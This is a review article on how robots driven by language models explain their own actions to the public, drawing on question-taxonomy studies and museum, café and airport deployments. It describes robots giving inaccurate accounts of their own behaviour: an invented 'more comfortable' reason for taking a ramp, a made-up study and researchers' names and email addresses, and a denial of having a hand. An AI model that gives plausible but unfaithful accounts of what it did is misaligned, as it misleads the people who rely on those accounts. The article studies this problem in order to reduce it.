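# How robots driven by language models explain their decisions to the public

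## What it means to question a robot run by a language model

Robots that use a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text to produce language, now guide visitors through museums, serve customers in cafés and interview patients in hospitals. People talk to these robots in ordinary speech, and some of their questions are about the robot itself, such as what it is doing, why it went that way, or what it would do if someone stepped in front of it. Answers to such questions are called explanations, and the study of how robots can give them is called explainable robotics. LLMs have made it easy to produce fluent answers, which used to be hard, so the difficulty now is making sure the answers are true.

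Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) state in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* that a truthful answer must be based on the robot's real capabilities, how it made its decision and records of what it executed. Without those data, they warn, an LLM "might simply confabulate the answers". Whether the LLM receives the data depends on how engineers have connected it to the rest of the robot.

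### Three arrangements

*Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, lists conversation, multi-step plans and executable code among the things LLMs produce for robots, and treats models that output movement as a separate type. Someone who wants an explanation needs to know which component determined how the robot would move. Most robots use one of three arrangements: the LLM only handles conversation, the LLM writes the plan, or a model outputs the movement directly.

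When the LLM only talks, other software moves the robot, such as a route planner or a behaviour tree (a hand-written hierarchy of conditions and actions that decides what the robot does next). The hospital robot in *FollowUpBot* (2025) has this design. Its navigation software locates the patient's bed, searches a map of the ward for a path, weighing distance against risk, and steers around moving obstacles. Near the bed, the robot slows down, confirms its arrival with a laser sensor, and only then hands control to the conversation module. A patient who asked why the robot had taken a longer route would be asking a module that took over only after the robot arrived.

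*Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an even clearer split between movement and speech in a small wheeled robot at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. Navigation software drove the robot towards a visitor when it had something to say and back to its place afterwards. GPT-4.1, an LLM from OpenAI, wrote the sentences. It received only the conversation so far and which of three buttons a human operator had pressed to request a remark. Neither input included any information about the driving, so GPT-4.1 would have had to guess if a visitor had asked why the robot had just rolled closer.

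An LLM computes its reply from the text in its prompt and from patterns it absorbed in training. The navigation software is a separate program that stores its distances, counts and route scores as numbers. Unless an engineer writes code that copies those numbers into the prompt, the LLM receives little besides the question and has to guess at the robot's reasons. The question "Why did you take the ramp?" already contains the fact that the robot took a ramp, and the LLM can complete the answer with the reasons people usually give for taking ramps, which it absorbed in training.

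Some published prompts leave out information that a robot would need to explain its actions. The museum guide in *Next-Gen Museum Guides* (2025) gives its LLM the robot's identity and abilities, its current location, the areas already visited and still to come, facts about the artworks, and the chat history. The robot can use these to answer "where are we?" or "what have we seen?" truthfully, but the list includes no reasons for the route. *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (Ashok, Babel and colleagues, 2026) examined the prompts in ten studies of LLM-driven social robots. Nine defined an identity for the robot, but none of the ten described its body or the limits of its sensors and movement. The ten studies are a selection, so the proportions may not hold across the field, but a robot whose prompt doesn't describe its body has little basis for explaining what that body did.

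In the planning arrangement, the LLM chooses what to do and conventional controllers carry it out. *Plan-and-Act using Large Language Models for Interactive Agreement* (2025) describes one such system. Recognition software turns the camera image into a few words about what the person is doing and whether they are looking at the robot. The LLM receives those words, along with the robot's goal and current action, and replies with the next action. A separate language tool then matches the reply to one of a fixed set of actions the robot can perform.

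A language model's decisions are much easier to explain, because their inputs are text that a designer can store. The model may also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text it produces as its reasoning before it answers or acts. A trace looks like an explanation, but experiments are needed to show whether it reports what drove the choice. The robot's action can also differ from the model's account. The matching tool may pick an action that differs from what the model wrote, or a controller may swerve around a child who was not in the plan. In some systems, the language model makes only part of the decision. SayCan, an early planner from 2022 described by *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025), combines the language model's suggestions with a value function, a learned estimate of what the robot can do in its surroundings. An explanation based only on the language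 model's part would omit why the robot passed over a sensible suggestion.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements directly. Its intermediate steps need not be words or conditions written by a programmer. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such end-to-end designs with modular ones, which produce intermediate signals that people can inspect, such as a planned path. A VLA alone has no planned path to inspect. A language model could describe a recording of the movement, but it would be describing it from the outside, much as a bystander would.

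Real robots combine these arrangements. *Ludi0.1* (Ludo Robotics, 2026) describes a humanoid in which a language model that also takes images picks one tool at a time, such as speaking, navigating, checking whether an object is within reach, or using the arm. Mostly conventional software handles navigation, while a VLA moves the arm in bursts of 30 steps, each burst lasting about one second. The surrounding program keeps a shared record of dialogue, images, decisions, tool calls and outcomes. In one demonstration, the robot was reaching for a Coke when the user remembered that her friend preferred Pepsi, and it switched cans. The shared record could support a true answer to "Why did you leave the Coke?" because it contains both the correction and the decision that followed. It doesn't contain an answer to "Why did your fingers close there?" because the VLA reports how its attempt ended, without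 a reason for the grip.

People who question a robot rarely know which arrangement it uses. As Love and colleagues point out, they ask why the robot did not go to the kitchen, and would not think to ask why its pose estimation failed. One everyday question can therefore involve several components, only some of which left information that could help answer it.

### Faithful, plausible, confabulated

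*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences to describe what people want from an explanation. They usually expect one or two causes, selected from a possibly endless list. Their questions are also contrastive, meaning that they take the form "why this and not that?", and even a bare "why?" usually has an unspoken alternative behind it. Explaining is also social, in that a good explainer fits the answer to what the listener already believes. Meeting these expectations is hard for a robot because it has to leave out most of the truth without misleading the listener.

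An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action, and plausible if it sounds right to the listener. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to keep the two apart, because an explanation can have either property without the other. They gave the example of a system in which one component makes a decision and a second, trained on human-written explanations, produces text to justify it. Such text will tend to be plausible but is not guaranteed to be faithful. The problem can be worse in a robot that uses its LLM only to talk, because the LLM may never receive the decision it has to justify.

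Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human evaluators cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the system well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. A visitor who nods at a robot's answer shows only that the answer was plausible. They worry most about explanations that are convincing but wrong, as when a judge relies on a false account of why a program rated a defendant likely to reoffend. Because any short account of a complex process loses something, they propose asking how faithful an explanation is and in which cases, rather than whether it is faithful. How to measure this remains unsettled, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

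A robot confabulates when it gives a fluent answer about its behaviour that no record or computation supports. The term comes from neuropsychology. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes patients with brain lesions who give confident, coherent and false reasons for what they did, and experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977 in which healthy people did much the same. The patients were not lying, because they believed what they said. An LLM can confabulate without believing anything, because it only has to produce a likely sentence. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a study of small talk with an LLM-driven robot, a participant asked the robot whether it was the one they had passed near an archway. It answered, "Yes, that's likely me." The system made up further information about itself from a list of fun facts, as its designers had prompted it to do.

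Having the same LLM both decide and explain might not solve the problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model produces its account of a decision by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how that process ran. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from the best-performing models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions that other models had made about the explaining models' behaviour. These explanations therefore carry information, but not reliably enough for a listener to accept any single one without checking.

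A robot's explanation is more reliable when it draws on a log, the time-stamped record of what the robot sensed, decided and did. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds the relevant stored records and a language model then writes an answer from them. The answer can still be unfaithful even if every word is true, because it may cite a genuine entry, such as the battery level, that played no part in the decision.

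### Outside the laboratory

Most people who test a robot's explanations in a laboratory have agreed in advance to meet it, read an information sheet, and perhaps had some training. Blair, Gregory and Foster (2025), who spent three days with a talking robot head in a large British church, point out in *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* that public spaces offer none of these advantages. Repeated sessions let a person build a mental model, meaning a set of beliefs about how the robot works and what it will do. Most of the church's visitors arrived without one and had no second session to build it. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025) reports that even during two weeks with rolling robotic trash barrels on one public plaza, most people were using them for the first time. An explanation in such a place has to be clear on first hearing to someone who does not know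 what a behaviour tree is.

Many of the people affected by a public robot are bystanders, people near it who did not choose to use it and have had no training with it. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) calls very brief, one-off encounters with bystanders commonplace, and *Walking with Robots* (2026) notes that they often do work for the robot, such as stepping aside or clearing its path. Bystanders have as much reason as anyone to ask what the robot is doing, but a system built around one customer's request may have no way to handle their questions.

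Groups and noise make it harder for a robot to understand a question. At the café in *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026), 68 of 148 orders came from groups, and the dialogue system could not tell who was speaking. "Why did you do that?" is hard to interpret without knowing who asked and what the robot had just done for that person. Lala and colleagues needed special software to separate voices from the noise of the Expo and to remove the sound of the robot's own loudspeaker. In the church, visitors mistook the microphone for a button and tapped it or picked it up, which spoiled the signal.

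A visitor who doubts a robot's answer also has no engineer to ask and cannot open the log as a developer could, so visitors come up with their own explanations. Rudaz and Licoppe (2025), in *Playing the Robot's Advocate*, recorded a man at a Paris science museum asking a dancing Pepper, a humanoid robot, for a joke. It did not respond, and two onlookers explained that it had not finished its dance. The robot then told him he could make it stop by saying "stop dancing". When he did, it replied that it could not, because it was not dancing. Everyone laughed, and one of the onlookers decided that it was trolling him. The onlooker had attributed a mismatch between the robot's speech and its body to a sense of humour, and nobody present could have shown that this was wrong.

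### The ramp and the lift, an invented example

In a hypothetical case, a hospital guide robot is leading a visitor to a ward on the next floor. Conventional software chooses the route and an LLM does the talking. The robot must take the quickest available route, and it may enter a lift only if at most 2 people are inside. The lift would take 40 seconds, but when it arrives, the camera counts 3 people inside. Waiting for the next one would add 120 seconds, for a total of 160, while the ramp takes 95, so the robot leads the visitor up the ramp. When she asks why, it says, "The ramp is more comfortable for you."

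The robot's answer does not give the real reason, but it is good in every other respect. It is short, kind and about the person who asked, and it fits the building, because hospitals have ramps for people who find other ways up difficult. She cannot see the rule or the camera's count, so nothing she can check contradicts the answer.

However, comfort played no part in the decision. The robot would still have taken the ramp if the visitor had been a marathon runner, or someone on crutches who dreaded the slope. With one fewer person in the lift, it would have taken the lift, because that route takes 40 seconds and the ramp takes 95. The robot's choice depended on the number of people in the lift and the two travel times, and the LLM had received neither. The LLM's answer is therefore plausible but unfaithful, and because no record or computation supports it, it is also a confabulation.

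The robot's mistaken answer matters even though the visitor reached her ward. She now believes that the robot prefers ramps for her sake, so she will be surprised tomorrow when the lift is empty and the robot takes it. If her knees are bad and she would gladly have waited another minute for the lift, she can't tell from the answer that time was the issue. The camera may also have miscounted the passengers. If the third was a reflection in a mirrored wall, she was well placed to notice, but she would have had a reason to say so only if the answer had mentioned the count.

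A faithful answer can be short: "I'm not allowed to enter a lift with more than two people in it, and I counted three. The ramp was quicker than waiting." This answer gives the causes and leaves out the times in seconds. The robot could add a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in conditions that would have led it to act differently: "With two people inside, I would have taken the lift."

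## What people ask robots

Engineers have to decide what a robot will record before anyone asks it a question, so they need to anticipate the questions. Wachowiak and colleagues collected 1,893 questions about household robots in 2025 from 100 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. None of the participants met a robot for the study. Each saw four or five of 15 videos and two of seven written reports, selected at random.

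The videos came from public demonstrations, lasted 35 seconds on average and showed robots folding a T-shirt, feeding a cat or stir-frying shrimp. The texts listed what a robot had done while its owner was out, and a few included a mishap such as a broken plate. After each scene, participants wrote two questions about the behaviour they had seen and two more that such a robot should be able to answer about its task and behaviour in general. They also rated each question's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers threw out 144 entries, most of them commands phrased as questions, like "Could you clean the fridge?"

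One researcher sorted the remaining questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories, deriving both from the questions themselves. A second person also sorted 96 of the questions, and the two agreed on 79% of those. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was .77, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreements have no right answer. For example, "Are you able to tell me if we're low on forks" could be about the robot's abilities or about the forks.

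### Twelve kinds of question

The largest category was questions about the details of what the robot did (21.4%), followed by questions about its abilities (12.6%), requests for it to assess its own work (10.7%) and why-questions (9.8%). The table lists all twelve categories, with an example of each and the information a robot would need to answer. Wachowiak and colleagues discuss that information for three categories: abilities, self-assessment and the state of the environment. For the other nine, the information listed is based on their definitions of the categories.

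| Category and share | Example from the dataset | Information the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Execution details, 21.4% | What kind of ingredients did you put in the salad? | A log of actions, objects, places and amounts |
| Abilities, 12.6% | Can you wash the dishes for me too? | A list of its skills, or a model that predicts which tasks it can achieve |
| Self-assessment, 10.7% | How easy did you find closing the cupboard? | Errors, retries and checks, its usual performance, and what the user expected |
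| Why, 9.8% | Why did you put the eggs in the fridge? | The goal, rule or condition behind the choice, and the alternatives |
| State of the environment, 8.1% | What items do we have to make a meal? | Stored observations with their times, and sometimes a fresh look |
| Time, 6.5% | How long did it take you to tidy the room? | Start and end times, and schedules |
| How did you know, 6.4% | How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes? | The source of each belief, such as a sensor reading or an instruction |
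| Mental state, 6.2% | Did you enjoy the task? | Its stored goals and picture of the world; for feelings, no record exists |
| Potential issues, 6.1% | What happens if you drop a piece of clothing? | Its rules for recovering from problems, or a simulation of the case |
| How did you decide, 5.4% | How did you pick the lunchbox items? | The options it compared and the criteria it used |
| Future actions, 4.3% | Will you dry the dishes after washing them? | The current plan, and what could change it |
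| Technical details, 2.7% | Are other humans able to give you tasks? | Specifications, battery level, and who may give commands |

A robot can answer many of these questions from its log if the log is detailed enough. If it has recorded only "cleaned the dishes", it cannot say which dishes it cleaned or how. The written reports in the study were similarly brief, and 36% of the questions people asked after reading them were about execution details, compared with 16% after the videos, which already showed those details. Someone who comes back to a finished job may therefore need more detail from the log than someone who watched.

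One participant wanted to know whether the robot had checked that the smoke alarm worked before it started cooking. If the robot's log has no entry for this, either the robot never checked or its software doesn't record such checks. The robot can answer truthfully only if engineers have specified which checks the log covers.

An LLM can easily misstate what a robot is able to do. Without a list of the robot's skills, it can still answer "Can you do that faster?" with a confident "yes", and the prompts that Ashok and colleagues examined left out the robot's physical limits.

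People who ask a robot "how did you know?" want to know where its belief came from. The hospital guide robot in the earlier example could answer that question about the crowded lift if its log linked the number 3 to a particular camera image. A VLA that has learned to tell clean dishes from dirty ones may have no such link, because its training spread that knowledge over millions of numerical settings.

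Engineers can't fully answer a question about a potential issue from a log, because the event hasn't happened. When a robot follows written rules, software can rerun them under the imagined conditions and report the result. This would work for the guide robot, whose rule about lifts also covers a lift with two people in it. With a vision-language-action (VLA) model, engineers might have to stage the situation and watch what the robot does.

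Of the 120 questions about the robot's mental state, 58 asked about its understanding, for example which jobs it thinks belong to cleaning a room. The robot can answer these from its stored instructions and goals. Another 38 asked about emotions, and an LLM that claims to have enjoyed a folding task is confabulating.

### The low rank of why-questions

Most research on explainable robots has concentrated on why-questions. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), a survey of the field, describes them as probably the most difficult and most important kind. But participants in the household study gave why-questions the second-lowest average importance (3.58), just above questions about the robot's mental state (3.53). They rated questions about potential issues highest (4.01). These averages come from a statistical model that adjusts for some people rating everything highly. A gap as large as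 the 0.43 points between questions about potential issues and why-questions would rarely arise by chance (p = .0007).

If the ranking holds, researchers have put much of their effort into about a tenth of the questions people ask, those about why a robot acted as it did. If a robot could explain only the reasons for its choices, its LLM's answers to most other questions would be guesses. These explanations also come after the robot has acted, but someone about to leave a robot alone with a hot pan wants to know beforehand what it will do if the oil catches fire.

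Older lists of question types have similar gaps. *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, an article about healthcare software, summarises a list by Lim and colleagues. The list covers a system's inputs, outputs and certainty, along with why, why not and what if. It leaves out what else the system can do and what it will do next, perhaps because people have less reason to ask these questions of a program that makes predictions than of a robot.

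However, why-questions rank low partly because of how the researcher divided the categories. "Why did you decide to pick an orange and not any other fruit?" counts as a why-question, while "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" belongs to a separate category, although a robot could answer both from the same record. Together, why-questions and the "how did you decide" and "how did you know" questions make up 21.6% of the total, about the same share as questions about execution details. The "how did you know" questions also scored 0.37 points higher than the why-questions, so people seem to value some accounts of a robot's reasoning. Wachowiak and colleagues acknowledge that one person's interpretation shaped the categories and that other schemes are possible.

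The choice of scenes also affects what people ask. Demonstration videos mostly show robots succeeding, and few people wonder why a robot succeeded at a task like folding a T-shirt. The researchers want to add videos in which robots make errors or break social norms.

The importance scores also need careful interpretation. Participants rated only the questions they had written, so anyone who didn't think of a "what if" question gave no rating for that type. Every category averaged more than 3.5, so people considered even the lowest-ranked questions fairly important. Ratings also varied across individuals by 0.58 points in either direction, more than the 0.48-point gap between the top and bottom categories.

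The small share of why-questions, only about one in ten, is more convincing because the wording of the instructions should have encouraged people to ask why. The instructions called for questions "in response to which the robot has to explain itself".

### When people want reasons

Why-explanations ranked much higher in an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 people watched 16 videos and rated how they would like the robot to respond after each one. The options included an apology, a request for help, and an explanation of why. The why-explanation was one of the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except when the robot simply did its job.

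The list of videos in *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024) helps to account for the difference. Only four of the 16 showed a success. The other twelve covered six kinds of trouble, with two videos for each:

- errors, in grasping or in speech
- uncertainty about a location or a path
- suboptimal behaviour, such as a poor choice of path
- inability, for example because of a broken wrist
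- violations of social norms, in conversation or in keeping a distance
- unforeseen circumstances

The two studies also measured different things. People in the 2024 experiment judged responses the researchers had thought of, whereas people in the later study had to come up with questions themselves. Someone who wouldn't think to ask for a reason may still welcome one when the robot offers it.

Other experiments also found that people want explanations when something goes wrong. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched videos of Baxter, a two-armed robot, failing to hand over a cup that was slightly out of its reach. The experiment had six versions, which varied how much the robot's movements revealed about the cause and whether it shook its head. Participants wanted an explanation in all six, even when the movements revealed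 the most, but what they wanted explained depended on what they had seen. When the robot shook its head without moving its arm, it appeared to be disobeying, and they asked why. When it did nothing, they wanted to know what it had been doing before.

People ask robots for reasons after surprises as well as failures. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) reports that participants asked why after a failure because they wanted to fix the robot, and after unexpected behaviour because they wanted to understand how it saw the situation. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, also linked surprise to wanting an explanation when they asked people about a robot that cleans a kitchen. Their participants preferred a short answer that gave the intention behind the confusing action and the circumstances that had mattered to the decision.

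These results suggest that people want facts and reassurance while a robot is working normally, and reasons when it does something they did not expect, so a robot that deals with the public needs to be able to give all three.

### Questions at a university open day

All of these studies told people which robot behaviour to consider. But Raza, Vitale and colleagues (2022), in *An in-the-wild study to find type of questions people ask*, let visitors to an open day at the University of Technology Sydney ask humanoid Pepper robots whatever they liked. The robots were there to answer questions about the university. They looked for the closest match in a stock of prepared questions and answers, and did not use an LLM. The researchers recorded 179 questions from 85 visitors.

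Fifteen of the questions (8%) were about the university or the building, including four about finding a toilet or a staircase. Another 24% were general factual questions that a web search could answer, on topics including sums and the weather. The remaining 68% were mostly greetings and questions about the robot. Visitors asked its name 22 times, and others asked how old it was, who had made it or whether it believed in God. Most people stopped after one or two questions.

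Prior knowledge of the university made no clear difference to whether visitors asked the robot about it. Thirteen of the visitors had just finished a guided tour, and their guide had told them to ask the robot any remaining questions. Two of them asked about the university, compared with one of the 11 who met the same robot without a tour. The groups are too small to rule out an effect.

Raza and colleagues also calculated that a robot able to answer every question about the university and every factual question, but none about itself, would have succeeded with 32% of the questions that the real robots attempted. The real robots succeeded with 54% because the researchers had given them answers about their preferences and origins. An LLM can produce such answers without preparation, but someone has to supply the facts for it to answer a question like "Where were you made?" truthfully.

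None of the repeated questions were about why the robot had just done something. Pepper stood still and answered questions, so it gave visitors few actions to wonder about. We can therefore learn little from the open day about what people would ask a robot that drives, carries things or guides people. In *Dobby* (2023), a robot based on GPT-4 led participants around a robotics laboratory, and they asked about their surroundings, including what "social navigation" meant and which robot was the coolest.

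The occasion probably matters as well. Raza and colleagues expect similar small talk at concerts and product launches, but mostly practical questions at a hospital reception or a visa office. They cite studies by Lee and colleagues of a robot receptionist, in which 40–50% of questions sought information. That figure included questions about the weather and the time. The study ran for weeks, so some people may have lost their curiosity about the robot.

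### Which findings apply to bystanders

None of these studies recorded what bystanders ask a robot working around them. The comparison between novices and more experienced users in the household dataset probably comes closest, since most people who pass a public robot are new to it. Among the 76 participants who rated their experience with robots at 3 or below on a 7-point scale, 23.3% of questions were about execution details, compared with 15.7% among the other 24. Novices also asked more about the state of the environment (9.8% against 3.1%), while the more experienced participants asked more about potential issues and how the robot made decisions. Only 4 of the 100 had ever programmed a robot, so most of the experienced group simply had some exposure to robots. Even so, it seems reasonable to prepare a public robot for plain factual questions first.

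The link between surprise and wanting a reason may also hold for bystanders. People who watched a video of a robot dropping something were more like bystanders than owners, because they had given it no instructions. But they were also safe. A pedestrian who finds a robot blocking the pavement might care less about why it stopped than about whether it will move when she steps past, and none of these experiments tested that. Surprise also depends on expectations, which many bystanders have had no chance to form.

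Other findings apply poorly to bystanders. Many of the questions about ability came from people who imagined owning a robot and wondered what other chores it could do. Questions about who controls the robot fell into the smallest category, but an owner mostly knows the answer already. A stranger might well want to know whose robot it is and whether it is filming. *Conversations with Andrea* (2025) reports that five visitors to a museum with a humanoid robot wanted a better explanation of why the robot was there. A log of the robot's actions could not answer that question, because it is about the museum's purpose.

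Attitudes to robots may matter as well. In the household study, people who felt more positive about robots rated their questions as more important (correlations of .33 and .32 on two scales). The researchers had also considered the opposite possibility, that sceptics might care more because explanations could help them to trust the robot. In the 2024 experiment, there was no significant link between attitudes and the responses people preferred. Both samples probably included few people who resented having a robot in their street.

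It is also unclear how many bystanders would ask a robot anything. *What Drives You to Interact?* (2025) notes from earlier fieldwork that people often ignore service robots, and that those who start a conversation often leave while the robot is still talking. By contrast, the visitors to the open day had chosen to approach Pepper, and some had queued for it. What people say in a survey may also not predict what they do. *Social Robots in the Wild and the Novelty Effect* reports that when researchers put a wine-recommending robot in a small supermarket, customers' behaviour suggested a very different opinion of it than the questionnaires did. The people who used the robot were also not the ones who had come to buy wine. Engineers can use the twelve categories as a checklist for a public robot, but they would need to record real encounters to learn how often each kind of question comes up.

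## How robots in public places respond today

Researchers have published detailed records of only a few robots talking with the public. Two worked in museums. *Conversations with Andrea* describes an android, a robot built to look human, that sat on a bench in the Mercedes-Benz Museum in Germany. *Next-Gen Museum Guides* describes Alter-Ego, a two-armed mobile robot that led tours of a maritime museum. Two others made coffee in university buildings. The robot arm in *RoboCafé in the Open* chatted with its customers. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left their robot's LLM switched off and filmed how people reacted when the robot made mistakes, which it did not explain.

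| Robot and place | What produced its answers | People and records | A main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea, car museum, six days in 2023 | ChatGPT 3.5 | 44 interviews, 4,436 requests | 36% of requests were personal questions to the robot |
| Alter-Ego, maritime museum | GPT-4o mini | 34 recruited participants | About half of the questions got a satisfactory answer |
| RoboCafé, university building, 12 days analysed | Task records for order progress, GPT-4o-mini for the rest | 108 customers, 148 orders | The robot recognised 16 of 40 return visits |
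| Coffee robot, university hallway, about three weeks | No answers, because the LLM was off | 49 people, 43 errors | People reacted to all but one of the errors |

No team with a talking robot reported checking whether the robot's answers about its own behaviour were true. Most evidence of false answers therefore comes from incidents that somebody noticed and wrote down, which show that a failure can happen but not how often. In *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!*, Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues (2025) describe six such incidents from their own experience. Only two clearly involve an LLM, one with a robot for public transport and one with a museum robot. A third, about a listening robot in a rest home, implies an LLM without naming one. The other three, about a patient interviewer, a wine adviser and a conference guide, do not mention one as part of the robot.

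Robots have since moved into airports, but public reports of them contain few measurements. In early 2026, San José Mineta International Airport in California began a four-month trial of José, a humanoid made by the start-up IntBot. KTVU's *Flying out of San Jose?* quotes a traveller who asked it about lunch, said she wanted a burger and got the name of a restaurant. According to Fox News' *AI robot now helps travelers at San José airport*, the airport wanted to know whether travellers would use the robot and whether it would reduce confusion and work reliably in a crowd. A robot could meet all three goals while giving false reasons for its actions. Yeniçağ's *Havalimanlarında insansı robotların dönemi başlıyor*, a Turkish news report, describes a test at Nuremberg Airport in which a robot answered questions about parking, restaurants and counters using an LLM that needed no internet connection.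 The report calls the test a success but gives no figures.

Hospital studies have also tended to look at how well the service works. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) cites a study from a geriatric unit that examined an LLM-equipped robot's performance, engagement and users' perceptions.

### Mishearing

Participants asked Alter-Ego an average of 7.3 questions each. It gave a satisfactory answer to 3.7 of them, said it lacked the information for 2.3, and failed to understand 1.3. In the museum's two noisiest areas, it failed to understand one question for every three visitors, compared with about one for every 17 in a quieter area. Noise is a likely cause, but the researchers did not vary noise alone, and visitors may have asked harder questions in some areas.

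When Alter-Ego asked someone to repeat a question, the person knew that something had gone wrong. An LLM can hide a mishearing, because it can write a fluent reply to whatever words the speech recognition software passes on. Axelsson and colleagues describe an incident before a university panel discussion, to which another speaker had brought a robot that usually worked in a technology museum. In the noisy room, a researcher greeted the robot and asked what it could do, and it replied, "I love you, too."

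The researcher concluded that the robot had misheard. The word "too" in the reply suggests that the speech recognition software had transcribed the greeting as "I love you", and that the LLM had responded fittingly to the wrong words. But the software could also have picked up somebody else's remark, or passed on a garbled sentence that the LLM answered with a stock phrase. The robot's programmer was standing beside the researcher, who later wondered whether the programmer was to blame. Nobody could tell from the reply alone which component had failed. A transcript of what the LLM received would have narrowed the possibilities, but the account does not mention one.

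Andrea's software saved transcripts but no audio, and it translated visitors' speech into English before sending it to ChatGPT. The researchers can therefore see what ChatGPT received, but cannot check it against what a visitor said. If a visitor complained that Andrea had answered a different question, the researchers could not tell from the log whether the visitor was right.

Robots without an LLM mishear people too. *Faulty Coffees* (Wilson, Robb and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot barista that the researchers put in a housing complex for over-50s in Stockton, England. It ran on an older kind of dialogue software and handwritten rules, and served 44 coffees to 32 people in five weeks. One resident never got a coffee because the robot could not hear them. Staff recalled that when the robot repeated itself, residents would often say it didn't matter and leave. A scripted robot like this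 can also give a reply that doesn't fit, but its designers have read every sentence it might say.

### Missing information about the body and the task

At the SmartUp! High Tide conference in Szczecin, Poland, in 2026, a reporter for the weekly Wprost asked a humanoid robot for a high five. It replied that it had no hand, although it visibly had one. The reporter says she does not know how the robot was built and so cannot identify the cause, but she suggests that its dialogue software may have been poorly connected to the software that controlled its movements and monitored its condition.

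In Andrea's logs, ChatGPT sometimes ignored the researchers' prompt to speak as an android. It apologised for the confusion and said it was an AI language model, which was true of ChatGPT but not of the android on the bench. Automatic sorting put 334 of 4,455 replies in a group that contained mainly such statements, along with some jokes. Describing a robot's body in the prompt may therefore not be enough to make the model speak as the robot, although ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

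LLMs can also invent facts about why a robot is there. When Axelsson and colleagues tested the public transport robot, they asked it why it was in the vehicle, and it repeatedly made up details of the experiment. When they asked who the researchers were, it gave names and email addresses of people who did not exist. They noticed the errors because they knew the real answers, but they expected that passengers would not notice. They added an instruction not to invent such details, but concluded that fixing problems one at a time would never end, because the LLM was meant to handle questions nobody had foreseen. They had a human operator type the replies instead, which caused long delays.

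Alter-Ego sometimes admitted ignorance. When a participant asked which ocean liner was the most beautiful ever built, it said it did not know and suggested asking the museum staff. An LLM-driven robot can therefore decline to answer, but the reported examples concern ships and paintings, so they do not show whether it would do the same when asked about its own actions.

RoboCafé uses a more dependable method to answer some questions. A small LLM first sorts each remark by topic. If a customer asks how the order is progressing, the software answers using the order and the arm's current step. Other remarks go to GPT-4o-mini, along with the order, the last 20 turns of the conversation and a label for the customer's facial expression, which is the only information it receives from the cameras.

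If a camera detects a hand in the arm's workspace, the software halts the arm within 0.2 seconds, plays a warning and announces when the space is clear. These announcements are truthful because the detection triggers them. The log also records the detection, but GPT-4o-mini's prompt does not include it. If someone who missed the warning asked a minute later why the arm had stopped, GPT-4o-mini might have to guess, unless the conversation it received included the warning.

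A robot may also lack information that its job seems to require. In the supermarket incident described by Axelsson and colleagues, a robot recommended a wine but could direct the customer only to its general category, which left two shelves to search. The customer gave up and chose another bottle. The researchers point out that an LLM might have made the conversation more natural but would not have provided the bottle's location.

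### Lost context between encounters

RoboCafé recognised returning customers by the email address they typed when ordering, and missed 24 of 40 return visits. One regular typed different gibberish each time, so the robot always greeted them as a new customer. The researchers did not store facial features because of concerns about consent and privacy, and identified the returning customers later by watching the videos.

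Even when the email address matched, the LLM received only a summary of the earlier visit, with the order, the topics discussed and a short overview. That might not be enough to answer a customer who asked why yesterday's coffee had taken so long. The detailed log might contain the answer, but the robot would have to find the right entry and match it to the customer.

The software could also split a single visit into several conversations. Five people from one group placed five orders in 16 minutes, and the software started a new conversation for each. If one of them had asked why a friend's drink came first, the robot would have had to connect two orders that it had handled separately.

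Andrea could have the opposite problem, carrying information over from one visitor to the next. Its software sent ChatGPT the conversation so far with every request, and someone had to reset the conversation by hand between visitors, which did not always happen. A visitor who asked Andrea to explain what it had just said could therefore get an answer influenced by a stranger's conversation. The researchers do not report any such case, and their logs do not reliably show where one visitor's conversation ended and the next began.

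### Errors without an acknowledgement

Another of the researchers was using the tablet on a humanoid robot in a conference foyer when the robot gestured and hit them. The blow did not hurt, but the robot carried on without acknowledging it. It is unclear from the account whether the robot had a sensor that could detect the contact. Without one, it could not have given a true answer to "Why did you hit me?", because its records would include the gesture but not the collision.

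A robot's log can also be wrong about what people heard. On two days, a RoboCafé customer turned off the speaker under the counter, but the software kept writing replies and recording them as spoken. If another customer had correctly complained that the robot never said their coffee was ready, the log would have wrongly shown that it had.

The tour-guide robot Alter-Ego ended two tours by mistake after participants said something ambiguous. Its LLM could end a tour when it judged that a visitor wanted to stop, or after 120 seconds without a spoken response. Visitors might not know which had happened, or that a remark could end the tour. Another participant, who had trouble making the robot understand, began to treat its arm gestures as signs of whether it had understood. Participants rated its competence slightly lower after the tour (5.39 on a 7-point scale) than before (5.66), although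 they felt closer to the robot.

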